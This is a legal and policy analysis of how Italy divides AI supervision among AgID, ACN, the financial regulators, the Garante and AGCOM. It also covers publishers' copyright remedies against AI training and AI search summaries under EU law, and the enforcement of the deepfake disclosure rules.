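In its decision of 27 May, AGCOM also set up a technical table, a standing forum to bring publishers and platforms together on pluralism and copyright on platforms that use AI. Google, FIEG and FISC, the federation of Catholic weeklies, had already asked to take part and became members. AGCOM invited other companies and associations in online news, naming social networks, search engines, press publishers and media trade bodies. It did not name companies whose main product is a chatbot, though the invitation is broad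 enough to include them.

Members are to exchange data and develop good practice on four subjects: how AI systems use copyrighted journalism, especially transparency and fair payment; opt-outs; how platforms select news; and how to detect AI-related disinformation. The agenda of this AGCOM-run forum therefore includes the third of Lasorella's open questions from 2025, how opt-outs work.

The table cannot issue orders. The decision opens by stating that the table should guarantee respect for copyright, but the tasks it then lists are discussion and shared practice. AGCOM keeps its existing regulatory and sanctioning powers and may adopt further measures depending on how the table's work goes. In July Lasorella said that participation was voluntary and that most of the relevant powers were European. He called the approach pragmatic and hoped for solutions, "even partial" ones.

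The first meeting was due on 15 July, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, and no agreement or code of practice appears to have resulted from the talks since. AGCOM's council must receive a progress report at least every six months, but the decision does not require AGCOM to publish it. Google has a reason to take part while the Commission considers the complaint against it, but it has less reason to agree to payments until the Court of Justice clarifies what the law requires.

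### A publisher that has opted out

Suppose a regional newspaper has a machine-readable opt-out on its website and keeps its investigative articles behind a paywall. It discovers that an AI model can reproduce long passages from these articles, and that a search engine answers questions about them with a summary so complete that readers have no reason to open them.

A pending case at the Court of Justice is the best guide to how EU law would treat the newspaper. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Fernández Carballo (2026), in *Beyond AI News Summaries*, calls it the first generative AI case to reach the Court. In a non-binding opinion delivered on 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to distinguish training a model from answering users with articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

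The newspaper's main remedy for the training is a civil action in a court's business section, where it can seek damages and an order to stop. It would rely on the copyright in its articles, because the special publishers' right covers online uses of press publications, and Szpunar does not consider training such a use. He accepts that training involves copying works, but finds that applying the mining exception to it neither conflicts with the works' normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rights holders. If the judges agree, a newspaper that had not opted out would probably lose. The exception does not protect the developer if the newspaper has validly opted out.

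The Italian newspaper's main difficulty would be proving that the developer used its articles in training. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and treated the questions about training as hypothetical, so the Court may not answer them. The Italian newspaper has better evidence than Like Company because it can point to the recited passages. AGCOM's May decision cites a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI, which found that models had memorised protected song lyrics and that training can therefore involve reproduction. The developer may still reply that it trained the model outside the EU, where Italian copyright law might not apply.

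The newspaper can also report the developer to the prosecutor under the new offence, but intent and location would be hard to prove, and a fine would not compensate the newspaper. The Commission can penalise a provider of a general-purpose model that has no proper policy for respecting opt-outs, but it cannot award damages. AGCOM can raise the matter at the technical table, but it probably cannot set fair compensation for the training if the Court follows Szpunar, because Article 43-bis covers the online use of press publications.

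The newspaper has more options over the search summaries. Szpunar regards answers built on retrieved articles as an online use of a press publication, an opinion that Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported as a setback for the company. The opinion does not make every summary unlawful. According to Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), an answer can infringe if it lets readers skip the article or if the system scraped the text past a paywall, but anyone can use the facts. The summaries of the newspaper's articles may meet both conditions. A court's business section could award damages and order the search engine to stop.

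This is also where AGCOM could do most. If the newspaper is willing to license its articles but cannot agree on a price with the search engine, it can ask AGCOM to set fair compensation, and the search engine must supply the information needed to calculate it. The Court's judgment in the Like Company case will largely determine whether Article 43-bis covers AI answers. Only the Commission could fine the search engine or demand changes to the service under the DSA over the wider effect on pluralism, and the newspaper would receive none of the fine.

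## Who supervises AI in Italy, and AGCOM's place

Article 20 of Law 132/2025 divides the supervision of AI between two government agencies, AgID and ACN. AGCOM wanted a defined role alongside them, not a share of general supervision. The Chamber added a clause that protects some of AGCOM's powers, but did not include it in the body where the agencies coordinate their work.

### The agencies and the Committee

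Under the final text that the Senato della Repubblica approved, AgID is Italy's notifying authority. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body before they can go on sale. AgID decides which bodies may issue these certificates and checks that they remain fit to do so. It also promotes the development of AI. ACN is the market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems and penalises breaches. It is also the single contact point with the EU institutions.

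The Bank of Italy, CONSOB (the securities regulator) and IVASS (the insurance regulator) also supervise AI in their own sectors. The EU AI Act provides for this so that the authority that already supervises a bank also checks the system the bank uses to decide who gets a loan.

Article 20(3) sets up a Coordination Committee in the Prime Minister's office. Its members are the directors general of the two agencies and the head of that office's Department for Digital Transformation. Senior representatives of the three financial regulators take part when the Committee discusses matters within their remit. The article gives no other authority a right to attend. It also requires the agencies to cooperate with other administrations and independent authorities, but does not specify how.

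### AGCOM's two requests

In his written text for the hearing, Lasorella offered the deputies two alternatives. They could add an express reference to AGCOM's powers, like the sentence that already protected those of the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority. Or they could let AGCOM attend the Committee when its subjects came up, as the financial regulators do. AssoSoftware's summary of the oral session includes both points but doesn't present them as alternatives. It adds that Lasorella justified the request to attend the Committee by citing AGCOM's work as Digital Services Coordinator and its dealings with the EU on digital services.

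A reference in the law would have helped AGCOM if someone challenged its right to act. A place on the Committee would have let it hear the agencies' plans and object before they acted.

In the parallel text printed by the Senato della Repubblica, the Senate's version of Article 20(4) preserves only the "competences, tasks and powers" of the Garante. The Chamber's version adds those of AGCOM "as Digital Services Coordinator", citing the 2023 decree that gave it the role. The deputies left Article 20(3) unchanged, so AGCOM did not gain a seat under that provision. The law preserves AGCOM's powers only in its role as coordinator, whereas it preserves the Garante's without qualification.

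At the same reading, the deputies added to Article 19 a committee of ministers, chaired by the Prime Minister or a delegate. It may invite "other interested parties", so AGCOM could attend if asked. But the committee steers research and development by bodies that the state funds or oversees, and has no role in supervising AI systems.

The parallel text does not identify who proposed the clause on AGCOM or why. The Chamber approved it seven weeks after Lasorella had asked for something similar, so the hearing may well have prompted it. But anyone who knew that AGCOM enforced the DSA in Italy could also have noticed that the bill protected one independent authority and left out the other.

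### What the clause protects

Article 20(4) preserves existing powers but creates no new ones. If AGCOM could not order the removal of a deepfake before the law, it cannot do so now. The clause also adds little protection for AGCOM's powers as coordinator, because they come from an EU regulation that an Italian law cannot override.

The clause probably affected the government most. Article 24 of the law lets the government issue decrees adapting Italian law to the AI Act, but requires it to stay within the limits of Article 20 when giving the agencies their powers. A decree that moved DSA tasks from AGCOM to ACN could have been challenged for exceeding those limits.

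The clause does not mention AGCOM's other powers, including those over broadcasters, fair compensation for publishers and online piracy. It does not strictly need to, because under Italian law a new statute displaces an older one only if it expressly repeals it, is incompatible with it or regulates the whole subject afresh. Law 132/2025 meets none of these conditions for the audiovisual media code or AGCOM's copyright powers.

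The omission could still cause some trouble in court. If AGCOM accused a television channel of doctoring footage with AI, the channel might argue that Parliament had preserved only AGCOM's role under the DSA and left everything else about AI to the agencies. The argument is weak, because AGCOM would be applying a ban on deceiving viewers that holds whatever tool the channel used. But AGCOM would not have to answer it if Parliament had given it a clause as broad as the Garante's.

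A more likely difficulty is that both authorities have jurisdiction. AGCOM could open a case against the channel for manipulating the news while ACN opened one for failing to disclose a deepfake. Article 20(4) does not settle which of them should go first or whether they must share evidence. They could sign an agreement on such cases, as Italian administrative law generally allows public bodies to do, but the law does not require them to.

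### Agencies or an independent authority

There are practical arguments for the government's choice. AgID and ACN already existed and had technical staff, while a new authority would have had to recruit as the AI Act's deadlines approached. The law treats cybersecurity throughout a system's life as an essential condition for protecting rights, which makes ACN a natural supervisor. The AI Act also takes many of its mechanisms from product safety law, and in Italy ministries do much of the product safety checking. A government body that inspects AI systems is therefore less unusual by the standards of product safety than by those of media regulation.

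The main objection is that the agencies answer to the government. The Prime Minister appoints and can dismiss ACN's director general. AGCOM is further removed from the government, though not entirely separate. Parliament elects its four commissioners, and the Prime Minister proposes its president.

Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, put the objection to the Chamber's Transport Committee in July 2026 (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*). She argued that the agencies lack the autonomy the AI Act requires, and found this especially troubling where they must check public administrations and the executive itself. She said it would have been better to have a single autonomous agency that consulted other authorities without giving them an active part in its analysis. This arrangement is close to what AGCOM had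 requested through the Committee.

Her argument reads too much into the AI Act. The Act allows a country to name several authorities. It requires them to act independently, impartially and without bias, but does not generally require them to be outside the government. The DSA is stricter because a coordinator must be free from external influence and may not take instructions from anyone. Italy could therefore give AI supervision to government agencies, but could not have given them AGCOM's role under the DSA on the same terms.

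Her practical concern is harder to reject, particularly for political content. If a consultant to an opposition party publishes an undisclosed deepfake of a minister, ACN must decide whether to impose a fine. Even if ACN handled the case fairly, the party would have reason to doubt a penalty from an agency whose head the Prime Minister can dismiss. Italy normally relies on an independent media regulator for this kind of dispute.

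Numerico also warned that AgID and ACN would have similar powers and would interfere with each other's work. The risk seems smaller than she suggested, because AgID oversees the bodies that certify systems and ACN oversees the systems themselves. She was more persuasive when she argued that giving the agencies the new work without additional public funds, as the government intended, would guarantee failure. A new independent authority would have had the same problem unless Parliament had funded it.

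Colucci's question at the 2025 hearing showed that there were also doubts about independence within the governing majority. Lasorella had good reason for declining to judge the agencies, since AGCOM would have to work with them whatever Parliament decided.

### The draft decree of 2026

The next opportunity to give AGCOM a defined place was the draft decree on the authorities' powers, which the Council of Ministers approved in preliminary form on 10 June 2026. Article 5 of the draft, which the Senato della Repubblica published as no. 421, lists ACN, the three financial regulators and, for certain uses, the Garante as market surveillance authorities, but not AGCOM.

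The draft would give the Garante a new role as market surveillance authority for high-risk systems used in areas such as policing, migration, justice and democratic processes. Law 132/2025 had only preserved its existing powers, in the same sentence that preserves AGCOM's. In its opinion of 29 July, Garante Privacy (2026) described the new role as limited. The draft treats the two bodies differently because Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves these sensitive areas for a data protection authority or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence. The Act has no such rule for media regulators, so EU law did not oblige the government to give AGCOM a role.

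The resulting division of work, combining the law with the draft decree, is as follows.

| Body | Role in supervising AI | Place on the Coordination Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk systems | Member |
| ACN | General market surveillance and contact point with the EU | Member |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS | Market surveillance of certain high-risk systems in finance and insurance | When their subjects arise |
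| Garante | Market surveillance of certain high-risk systems, including some used in policing, justice and elections | None |
| AGCOM | None under the AI Act; keeps its DSA powers | None |

One category given to the Garante is close to AGCOM's work. The AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A chatbot built to win over undecided voters would therefore come under the Garante, although AGCOM polices political airtime and deals with the large platforms during campaigns. Article 9 of the draft provides for ACN and the Garante to work together on systems that serve the same areas but are not high-risk, again without mentioning AGCOM.

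Article 12 of the draft repeats the law's saving clause, "as Digital Services Coordinator", word for word in the paragraph on who attends the Committee. That paragraph again includes the financial regulators and leaves out AGCOM. The draft does not consistently follow the obvious justification for this, which is that the financial regulators supervise AI systems under the AI Act and AGCOM does not. The Garante would become a market surveillance authority and still have no seat. CONSOB would have one even though, according to the government's explanatory report, the Bank of Italy and IVASS are responsible for the high-risk financial systems currently listed.

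The draft would also make a seat on the Committee more valuable, because the Committee could give common guidance on agreements between authorities and on the guidelines they issue about the AI Act. It could, for example, influence ACN's advice to broadcasters on disclosing deepfakes without hearing from AGCOM, which regulates broadcasters. The draft defines the Committee's purpose as coordination between the two agencies and other bodies, including independent authorities, whereas under the law the Committee serves mainly to connect the two agencies.

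The government had until 10 October 2026 to adopt the decree. It is unclear whether it did so, and with what changes. The draft probably needed some revision because the EU amended the AI Act on 8 July, five days after the draft reached Parliament. *Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (Orlando and Zampone, 2026), a digest of digital law, includes an account of the amending regulation, which changes the Act in 43 points.

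### Enforcing the deepfake rules

ACN's power to enforce the disclosure of deepfakes under Article 50 of the AI Act comes from its general responsibility for inspections and penalties under Italy's AI law. Neither the financial regulators nor the Garante has a special competence that would displace ACN's in ordinary deepfake cases. The explanatory report to the draft decree lists breaches of transparency duties among those that the market surveillance authorities could fine. The Commission's AI Office keeps its own powers over general-purpose models and over systems that a company builds on its own model, so it may enforce some duties on the makers of AI tools.

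For less serious breaches, the draft would let ACN order the person responsible to stop, or publish a statement naming them, instead of fining them. Fines for individuals would be half as high as those for companies, whether the person forgot a disclosure or left it out on purpose.

AGCOM could still start a case indirectly, because Article 16 of the draft lists reports from other authorities among the grounds on which ACN opens proceedings. If AGCOM found an undisclosed deepfake while monitoring television, it could act against the channel under its own rules and pass the file to ACN, which would then decide what to do about the breach of the AI Act.

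Another possible route is Article 77 of the AI Act, under which authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems. Each country draws up its own list of these authorities. The draft requires the market surveillance authorities to coordinate with those on Italy's list, but does not name the listed authorities, so it does not show whether AGCOM is one of them. Being on the list could help AGCOM examine a system designed to sway voters. It would help much less with everyday deepfakes, because the tools that produce them are generally not high-risk.

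AGCOM has a firmer basis in the DSA. It can ask the Commission to examine how a very large platform deals with AI-made content, as it did over Google's AI summaries. It can also act directly against smaller platforms established in Italy, for instance if they have no proper system for users to report illegal deepfakes. The 2026 report by AGCOM's expert committee has a chapter on these powers. It is dated 17 June, a week after the Council of Ministers approved a draft decree that left AGCOM's place unchanged.
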